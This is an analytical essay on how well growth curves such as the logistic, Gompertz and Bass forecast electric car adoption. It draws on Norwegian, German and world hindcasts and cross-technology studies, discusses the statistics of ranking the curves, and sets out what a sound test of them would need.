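In Norway, forecasters can check the curves against nearly the whole rise in battery electric cars' share of new car sales. *From Fossil Fuels to Electric* (Karakuş, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, gives shares of 31.2% for 2018 and 42.4% for 2019. Daily Sabah's *Electric vehicles take record 96% share of Norway car market in 2025* gives 88.9% for 2024 and 95.9% for 2025. *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%* (Ackx, 2026) reports a monthly record of 98.7% in August 2026.

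A simple hindcast can use the first two of these shares. With a ceiling of 100%, two observations determine a logistic or a Gompertz curve. On the logistic curve, the odds of a new car being electric rise by 62% a year.

| BEV share of new cars | 2018 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 31.2% | 42.4% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Logistic through 2018 and 2019 | 31.2% | 42.4% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
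| Gompertz through 2018 and 2019 | 31.2% | 42.4% | 83.0% | 87.2% |

In the hindcast for Norway, the logistic curve is almost exact five years ahead and within three percentage points six years ahead, while the Gompertz curve is too low by six and nine points respectively. World cumulative sales with early data gave the opposite result, but the two findings don't conflict. By 2019 Norway was two-fifths of the way to a known ceiling, so the logistic curve was no longer close to exponential. The hindcast also tested the upper half of the curve, where the Gompertz approaches its ceiling slowly.

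This evidence comes from only one country and two observations, and Norwegian policy favoured a quick end to petrol and diesel sales. The government aimed for all new cars to be emission-free by 2025, and it taxed petrol and diesel cars heavily. A tax deadline also contributed to the rise of seven percentage points in 2025. AutoBuzz's *96% of new car sales in Norway last year were EVs* (2026) reports that buyers rushed to register cars before value added tax changed on 1 January 2026. They registered 35,188 new cars in December, 158% more than a year earlier.

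In *Estimating the Growth of Electric Vehicles & Tesla Sales*, Gines compared several S-curves, each with a 100% ceiling, with Norway's combined BEV and PHEV share and kept the closest match. The result shows that an S-curve can describe Norway's record, but it is an in-sample fit made when the share was already above 90%, so it gives little assurance about forecasts for markets at an early stage of adoption. Gines applied the same approach to the world and got a sales share of around 80% in 2030. Reaching that from the 29% the IEA expects for 2026 would take a rise of almost 13 percentage points a year.

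Forecasts of the Norwegian fleet were less accurate than the two-point forecast of the sales share. Rietmann and colleagues expected electric vehicles to make up 45% of cars on the road in 2025 and half in 2026. The IEA estimates that the share was a little over a third at the end of 2025, so this forecast was too high, as were those of Jung and colleagues.

Forecasts based on curves of first purchases were also wrong about when Norwegian sales would peak. Rietmann and colleagues forecast a peak of 166,000 electric cars in 2022, followed by a slow decline. Karakuş, using several more years of data, fitted a Bass curve to monthly registrations of BEVs and PHEVs and also put the peak in 2022. The fitted parameters imply roughly 100,000 sales in 2025.

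Norwegians in fact bought far more, about 175,000 plug-in cars in 2025. electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026) reports 172,233 new BEVs, and The Brew News reports 2,751 PHEVs. The December rush inflated the total, but demand did not collapse afterwards. *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026) reports 20,196 new BEVs in November 2026, the best November so far.

The Bass curve had to decline because it capped cumulative sales at 1.39 million cars, about half the number on Norwegian roads. But registrations include replacement purchases. If Norwegians keep buying more than 100,000 new cars a year and nearly all are electric, cumulative sales will pass that cap within a few years.

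Karakuş also fitted generalized Bass models, which allow for temporary changes in the speed of adoption that the thesis calls shocks. A model with a sudden shock that fades gave a ceiling on cumulative sales of 1.24 million. A model with a constant boost from 2014 to 2023 gave 3.04 million, more than the total number of cars in Norway, and one that combined both types of shock gave 1.29 million. These fits and the plain Bass curve all had an R-squared above 0.9996 on cumulative sales. The fits therefore left the ceiling uncertain by a factor of more than two, even though new car sales were already almost entirely electric.

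## One country's series against tests on many

In the hindcasts so far, the logistic curve did best for Norway's sales share, and the Gompertz curve did best in most forecasts of the world total. Each result comes from a single series, so neither can show which curve to choose for another country. More tests on the same series help less than one might expect.

### Why one series cannot rank the curves

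A country's sales record reflects only one set of shocks. Germany ended its purchase subsidy abruptly in December 2023, and nobody can observe how sales would have developed if it had ended in 2021 or never existed. A curve whose growth happens to slow when a subsidy ends gets a low error, even though it contains no information about subsidies. For both Germany and the world, the ranking of the curves reversed when the forecast origin moved by a few years.

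Forecasts made from different origins in the same series are not independent tests, because they share much of their data and many of their outcomes. The hindcast of ten curves made 66 forecasts per curve for the world but checked them against only 11 recorded totals. The fit to data up to 2020 used the same ten observations as the previous year's fit, plus one more. All the forecasts for 2025 are checked against the same total, so an unusual 2025 would affect the errors from all eleven origins.

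When ten curves are compared, one will have the lowest error even if all are equally good, and that error will understate the curve's expected error. If each curve has an expected error of 20%, and the errors vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the lowest of the ten will average about 12%. Errors on the same series are not independent, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

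The researcher also chooses the origin, the horizon, the ceiling and the error measure. Three origins and four error measures give twelve rankings. If three curves were equally good and the rankings were independent, a researcher's preferred curve would have a 99% chance of coming first in at least one. Real rankings are not independent, so the chance is lower, but a researcher who checks enough of them can usually find one that supports the preferred curve.

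### How many countries a ranking needs

If two curves are equally good, each has an even chance of winning in any one country. The sign test asks how often such luck would produce a result as lopsided as the one observed. For 15 wins or more out of 20 independent countries, by either curve, the probability is

$$2\sum_{i=15}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = 0.041$$

Fourteen wins would not meet the usual 5% standard, because luck alone would produce a result at least that lopsided 12% of the time. With fewer than six countries, even a unanimous result would not meet it. A single country gives no evidence on this test, because one curve would win even if the two were equally good.

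The test can also miss real differences. A curve that is better in three-quarters of countries would win in at least 15 of 20 countries only 62% of the time. If it were better in 65% of countries, a researcher would need about 85 independent countries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Countries are not independent, however. They buy many of the same models, battery prices follow much the same path everywhere, and the pandemic affected them all at once. If the results in any two countries have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ countries are worth roughly

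$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 countries are worth about seven. With 0.3 they are worth only three, too few for any result to pass the sign test.

Adding other technologies from the same countries helps only partly. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the same countries tend to lead or lag in one technology after another. Five technologies in each of 20 countries therefore provide much less information than 100 unrelated series.

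The 17-country study by Jung and colleagues is weak evidence that the Bass curve is better than the exponential or the logistic. Bass had the lowest error in eight countries, more than either of the others. But if all three curves were equally good and the countries were independent, one of the three would have the lowest error in at least eight countries about half the time.

### What one series can still show

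A single series can show that a forecast was badly wrong. World sales of BEVs passed Dhakal and Min's estimated ceiling within seven years, so that forecast was wrong whatever happened in other markets. The logistic curve fitted to world data up to 2014 predicted eleven times the recorded total for 2025. These failures are evidence against the combination of curve, ceiling and fitting method, because the same curve with another ceiling could have given a different forecast.

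A single country's series can also support a useful local forecast. Someone planning charging stations in Norway needs a curve that works for Norway, even if it performs poorly in Italy. Past errors also help planners judge the uncertainty. In the German hindcasts, Gompertz forecasts for 2025 ranged from 56% too low to 60% too high, so planning for a single number would be risky.

One of the four principles in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) is that short-term forecasts are good indicators of whether a diffusion model is appropriate. A forecaster with one country's series can therefore discard a curve that forecasts the next year or two badly. The remaining curves may still disagree about later decades.

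### Earlier contests between curves

Researchers have compared growth curves across products for decades. One example is Peg Young's *Technological growth curves: A competition of forecasting models* (1993). Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte (2023) cite it in *Spatially-explicit probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* as evidence that projections vary greatly between models and are sensitive to the choice of parameters.

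Meade and Islam reviewed such comparisons and concluded that no single diffusion model is best for all processes. They also found that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, which is consistent with the evidence that extra parameters make estimates from short series less stable. According to Wagenvoort, they also compared 22 S-shaped curves and found that a curve's symmetry mattered more than its exact formula.

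Another of their principles is that forecasts using only past data and a fixed ceiling estimated from those data are difficult to beat. This is harder to reconcile with electric vehicle sales, because the world and Italian forecasts with estimated ceilings failed within a few years. Both used data from well before the market matured, when estimates of the ceiling are worst.

MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, fitted four curves to 25 data series for products losing ground to newer ones. The Bass and logistic curves consistently did better than the Gompertz and the log-logistic, another S-shaped curve. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations did as well as or better than all four curves.

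This does not necessarily favour the Bass and logistic curves for electric cars, even though petrol cars lose whatever share electric cars gain. A Gompertz curve is not symmetric, so if the electric share rises along one, the petrol share falls along its mirror image, which differs from a Gompertz curve fitted to the decline. The straight line's success is easier to apply, because any forecast for the next year or two should at least beat a straight line.

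### A test on 120 technologies

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), is the largest recent comparison (a version of it is also a chapter of Wagenvoort's thesis). They collected 1,362 series and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, so the later course of each technology was mostly known.

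Their preferred curve is a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, from the same family as the Richards curve, with the shape parameter $\beta$ fixed at two-thirds. It inflects at 46% of its ceiling, and its early growth rate is nearly constant, like a logistic's. If a market stood at 1% of its ceiling in year 0 and 5% in year 5, as in the earlier example, this curve would put it at 77% in year 20, compared with 88% on the logistic and 44% on the Gompertz.

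For each technology, the researchers cut the series off when it reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its ceiling and forecast the rest. Only 68 technologies had the required five observations by the 5% point. The researchers fitted every curve with the same Bayesian method, which started from the same broad assumptions about growth and ceilings and updated them using each technology's early data.

They measured the error as the absolute logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, then took the median across technologies. Unlike MAPE, this measure gives the same error for a forecast of twice the outcome as for one of half the outcome. The table converts the thesis's results for forecasts made at 5% into factors, where a factor of 2 means the typical forecast was double or half the outcome.

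| Adoption when checked | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The Gompertz curve was the most accurate up to 25% of the ceiling, and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve was the most accurate from 50% onwards. The logistic curve was less accurate than the Bertalanffy–Richards curve at every stage.

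According to its abstract, the working paper's forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from a 5% origin and decades ahead. The thesis's errors are somewhat larger, typically a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 for most horizons up to 30 years when the horizon is measured in years. The thesis equates a logarithmic error below 1 with an error below 100%, but a natural logarithm of 1 corresponds to a factor of 2.7. The solar forecasts differ slightly between the working paper and the thesis, so the errors may differ too.

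An error of a factor of 2.5 would be a considerable achievement for a forecast made so early, but it is very large for someone planning a power grid. If the typical forecast were 40 million electric cars, actual totals of 16 million and 100 million would both be within the ordinary range of error.

### How firm the ranking is

The ranking changes when the curves have more data. The next table shows the typical error factor, averaged over all later stages of adoption, and the median bias. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

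| Data to | Bertalanffy–Richards: error, bias | Logistic: error, bias | Gompertz: error, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5, −7% | 2.9, −2% | 2.7, −47% |
| 10% | 2.1, +7% | 2.2, +22% | 1.9, −28% |
| 25% | 1.8, +12% | 1.9, +16% | 1.5, −12% |
| 50% | 1.4, +35% | 1.6, +27% | 1.3, +13% |

The Gompertz curve had the lowest average error from every origin except the earliest. Wagenvoort's explanation is that the curve's bias toward low forecasts partly cancels noise that would otherwise push them too high. This is reasonable at 10%, but at 25% the three curves have biases of about the same size, and at 50% the Gompertz curve has the smallest. Its accuracy at those stages therefore deserves more weight than the thesis gives it.

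Wagenvoort also objects that the Gompertz forecasts were badly overconfident. Far too many outcomes fell outside their predicted ranges, especially when the forecasts were made from early data. This is a strong reason not to use the Gompertz curve to predict a range of outcomes, but a planner who wants a single-number forecast for a half-developed market could still prefer it.

The Bertalanffy–Richards curve also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its $\beta$ of two-thirds after studying the full histories of the same 120 technologies. The logistic and Gompertz curves have fixed shapes that were not tuned to these data. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the tests are therefore not fully independent. It would have been fairer to choose $\beta$ using half of the technologies and test it on the other half. The advantage is probably small, because fitting one number to 120 technologies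 leaves little room for overfitting.

Even on nearly complete histories, the curves fit the data almost equally well, with a median adjusted R-squared of 0.91 for the Gompertz and about 0.93 for the others. Forecast error depended much more on the stage of the market than on the choice of curve. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve's error factor fell from 2.5 to 1.8 when the forecast was made at 25% of the market ceiling instead of 5%. Switching from the logistic to the Bertalanffy–Richards at 5% reduced the factor only from 2.9 to 2.5.

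None of the curves described the technologies completely. The researchers also simulated series that followed the Bertalanffy–Richards curve exactly, apart from noise, and forecast those. Beyond about 15% of the ceiling, errors on the real data were larger than almost all of the errors on the simulated data. At the 5% origin, the typical growth-rate estimate for the real data was about 25% below the full-series estimate, compared with 6% below the true value in the simulations.

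The thesis also tests the Bass curve, whose forecasts were much too low and whose predicted ranges were very unreliable. Wagenvoort draws no strong conclusion from this test because the starting assumptions were not adapted to the Bass curve. A more specific reason for caution is that the test fixed $q/p$ at 14 to put the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling, whereas the Bass curves fitted to Italian and Danish electric cars have ratios above 10,000.

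This difference changes the early forecasts. With a ratio of 14, independent purchases account for more than half of the adoption rate when a market is at 5% of its ceiling. Percentage growth then falls quickly, and a curve fitted to early data will tend to project too little growth. With a ratio above 10,000, the Bass curve is almost a logistic at the same stage. The test is therefore evidence against one restricted Bass curve and gives little information about the Bass curves that electric vehicle forecasters normally fit.

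Another result helps explain why studies disagree about the Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort simulated technologies with different growth rates and starting dates, then averaged the logarithms of their growth rates at each date. The average declined as it would for a Gompertz curve, even when every individual technology followed a logistic or Bertalanffy–Richards curve. This happened partly because the average mixes technologies at different stages, and partly because taking logarithms of noisy growth rates pulls the average down.

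A researcher who pools countries to find a typical growth pattern could make the same mistake. This result does not directly explain the Gompertz curve's success on the world total, because that total is a sum of sales, not an average of growth rates. But the combined sales of countries at different stages may not follow the curve that fits each country, which is a reason to test countries separately.

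### Wind and solar power

Like electric cars, wind and solar power depend on government policy, and many countries have long records of both. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) uses national data to show that their growth departs from a simple S-curve. Growth is erratic at first, then accelerates briefly until the technology supplies about 3% of electricity. After that, it continues at a fairly steady pace for many years, with bursts and slowdowns.

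The steady pace is typically about 0.7 percentage points of electricity generation a year, slower than the first peak in growth. The researchers developed measures of a country's phase and pace of growth. In hindcasts, these measures did better than recent yearly trends and the parameters of fitted S-curves. The February preprint of the study, *Beyond S-Curves* (2026), reports that the measures were also more robust than analogies with earlier technologies.

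*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, gives figures for how fitted curves can fail. It used data up to 2015 to forecast wind's and solar's shares of world electricity in 2023.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 7% | 5.3% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential growth | 13% | 12% |
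| The researchers' model | 7.8% | 4.8% |

Electric vehicle forecasts have also been too high or too low, depending on the ceiling used. Similar errors in forecasts for wind, solar and car markets are better evidence of a general problem with handling the ceiling than errors in any one of these series would be.

The researchers' own model, PROLONG, works from national data. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that took up a technology at different times. Adoption in each country followed either a logistic curve or a bilogistic one, which adds a second burst of growth. They trained a machine-learning method on these simulations to relate early national growth to the later world total, then applied it to real national records.

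PROLONG also outperformed simple extrapolations for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. The comparison somewhat favours PROLONG, because the researchers tried versions with logistic, bilogistic and mixed national curves and kept the best one for each technology. The published comparisons use only logistic and exponential curves, so they do not show whether a Gompertz or Bass curve would have done better.

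Two methods that pass tests on many series can still disagree. PROLONG's median forecast is that solar will supply 21% of world electricity in 2050. If electricity generation doubles from its 2024 level of 31 petawatt-hours, that would be about 13 petawatt-hours. Wagenvoort's median is about 80 petawatt-hours, with a 90% range from 13 to 470, so PROLONG's median would be at the very bottom of that range.

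### Combining several curves

A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is best can average their forecasts, which works well when the curves are wrong in opposite directions. In the world hindcasts with data to 2019 or later, the Gompertz forecasts for 2025 had an average error of 19% and the logistic forecasts 18%. A plain average of the two would have had an error of 8%, because the Gompertz was usually too low and the logistic too high.

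With earlier data, the same average would have done much worse than the Gompertz alone. Its error for forecast origins between 2014 and 2018 would have been about 185%, compared with 23% for the Gompertz, because the logistic forecasts were so far off. The average would also have done worse than the Gompertz for Germany from 2019 onwards, where both curves were usually too high and averaging could not cancel their shared error.

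Weighting models by their past performance can limit the influence of a bad curve. Zielonka and colleagues combined 12 S-curve models for solar panels, heat pumps and BEVs in 2,148 Swiss municipalities. They fitted each model to the early years in each municipality, produced a range of forecasts, and checked it against later years. They gave more weight in the combined projection to the models that had forecast better.

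Their measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside the forecast range. The Bertalanffy and Richards models had the lowest average scores and the lowest MAPE, but the best model varied between municipalities. Forecasts with ranges were more accurate than single fitted curves, which tended to be too low.

The BEV data began in 2015 and the first fits ended in 2017, so those fits had only three annual observations, which cannot reliably determine even a three-parameter curve. The researchers tested forecasts one to four years ahead against sales from 2018 to 2021. The municipalities shared the same national policies, available car models and four test years, so they provide far fewer than 2,148 independent tests. The results are strong evidence about differences within Switzerland in that period, but much weaker evidence about other countries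 or longer horizons.

In the published version, *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level*, the combined model's median forecast was 1.4 million Swiss BEVs in 2050, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 2.8 million. The forecast range was noticeably wider for BEVs than for solar panels or heat pumps. Testing forecasts up to four years ahead cannot establish whether the range for 2050 is wide enough.

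Weights can also become outdated. In the world hindcasts, weights based on errors observed before 2019 would have gone mostly to the Gompertz, just before the three origins at which the Bass and logistic did better. A forecaster can reduce this risk by basing the weights on data from many countries and keeping them nearly equal unless the differences in past accuracy are large.

### From other technologies to cars

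Electric cars have spread quickly, but not exceptionally quickly, compared with the 120 technologies. World cumulative sales grew by 36% in 2025, which implies an initial growth rate of about 0.36 a year on the Bertalanffy–Richards curve if the ceiling is the whole car fleet. The median rate was 0.34 for communication and information technologies and 0.21 for the rest. About 28% of technologies spread faster than electric cars, according to the distribution that Wagenvoort fitted to the growth rates.

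That similarity gives some reason to apply the results to cars, but what the series measure also matters. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that researchers should not treat total stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. A result for the number of mobile phones in use is more relevant to the electric car fleet than to electric cars' share of sales. Comin and colleagues found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. The curve that best fits electric kilometres driven could therefore differ from the one that best fits the number of cars.

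Cars last much longer than phones, and the number of new cars sold each year limits how fast the fleet can change. In Germany, the electric share of the fleet could rise by only about six percentage points a year even if every new car were electric. A curve based on mobile phones could easily exceed that limit, as several electric vehicle forecasts have.

The bursts and slowdowns in wind and solar power resemble those in Germany's electric car sales. *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action* (2026) says such technologies are hard to anticipate partly because of backlash and policy reversals. In *Beyond S-Curves*, Jakhmola and colleagues argue that their approach is relevant to other energy technologies that depend on policy. It would need testing on electric cars, whose speed of growth is very different from that of wind and solar power. In Norway, the electric share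 of new car sales rose by an average of nine percentage points a year from 2018 to 2025.

In the June study, the peak growth of leading countries was a reliable upper limit for world growth, which could help check car forecasts. Gines's forecast for electric cars would require the world sales share to rise by almost 13 percentage points a year until 2030, well above Norway's average. Norway's share rose faster than that in some years, so this does not rule the forecast out, but the world would have to keep up an exceptional pace for four years.

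All these tests may be too favourable because researchers mostly study successes. Suppose ten technologies each reach 100,000 users, after which six grow to ten million and four stall at 200,000. A method fitted and tested only on the six would forecast a hundredfold increase, which would be 50 times too high for each of the other four.

The 120 technologies all came close to their ceilings, and products that few people bought seldom leave long records. Forecasters therefore cannot use Wagenvoort and colleagues' results to estimate how likely a new technology is to stall. The thesis reports similar results for a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies, but that set has the same bias towards products that people thought worth recording.

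Electric cars as a whole are unlikely to fail, since they already make up a quarter of world car sales. The bias is a bigger concern for plug-in hybrids, which could lose their market to BEVs, and for countries where sales have barely begun. It also affects estimates of the ceiling, because a technology can succeed and still level off well short of the whole market.

### What a sound test would need

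In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) found that overfitting, biased data selection and ad hoc assumptions had made some technology forecasts unreliable. A sound test of electric vehicle curves would have to prevent all three problems, so researchers should choose the series, curves, ceilings, fitting method and error measures before seeing any results. This matters especially for electric vehicles because published forecasts vary greatly in their data and methods, as Domarchi and Cherchi found.

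The test should cover many countries, including those where sales stalled, and use the same ceiling rule and treatment of the first observations for every curve. It should be run once with ceilings fixed at the size of the fleet and once with estimated ceilings, since a single rule may favor one curve. A separate test on electric vehicles' share of sales would be useful because its limit is known to be 100%.

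Researchers should forecast from several origins in each country, some before and some after major policy changes. They should report errors separately for each origin and horizon, because an average can hide a change in which curve is more accurate. When they judge whether one curve is better than another, each country should count once, however many forecasts are made for it. Countries with closely linked markets or policies should count for less.

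Researchers must set aside some countries and years until the end. If they choose a shape parameter, a set of weights or a covariate using half of the countries, they can test it on the other half. Later years provide a second check that no country's early data can influence. Setting data aside is particularly important when researchers try many versions. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* creates up to 72 projections for each technology and country, so some will match past data by luck. It covers eight technologies, including BEVs, hybrids and fuel cell cars, in 39 countries, which would be broad enough for a comparison of curves.

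Every curve should also have to beat simple benchmarks, such as a straight line through the last three observations or an equal average of all the curves. World electric car sales had been rising by about 3.5 million a year, and adding that to the 2024 figure would have forecast 2025 sales to within a few percent, whereas the Bass curve fitted to data up to 2024 was 41% too high. Adding a constant amount would have missed the fall in sales in early 2026, so this benchmark also needs testing over several years.

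Finally, forecasters should give ranges, and the test should check how often outcomes fall inside them. Correct 90% ranges would contain the outcome in about 18 of 20 countries. If the countries were independent, five or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time and would suggest the ranges were too narrow. In Wagenvoort's test, outcomes exceeded the upper limits of even the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts more often than they should have, so the researchers widened the ranges before applying the method to solar and wind power.
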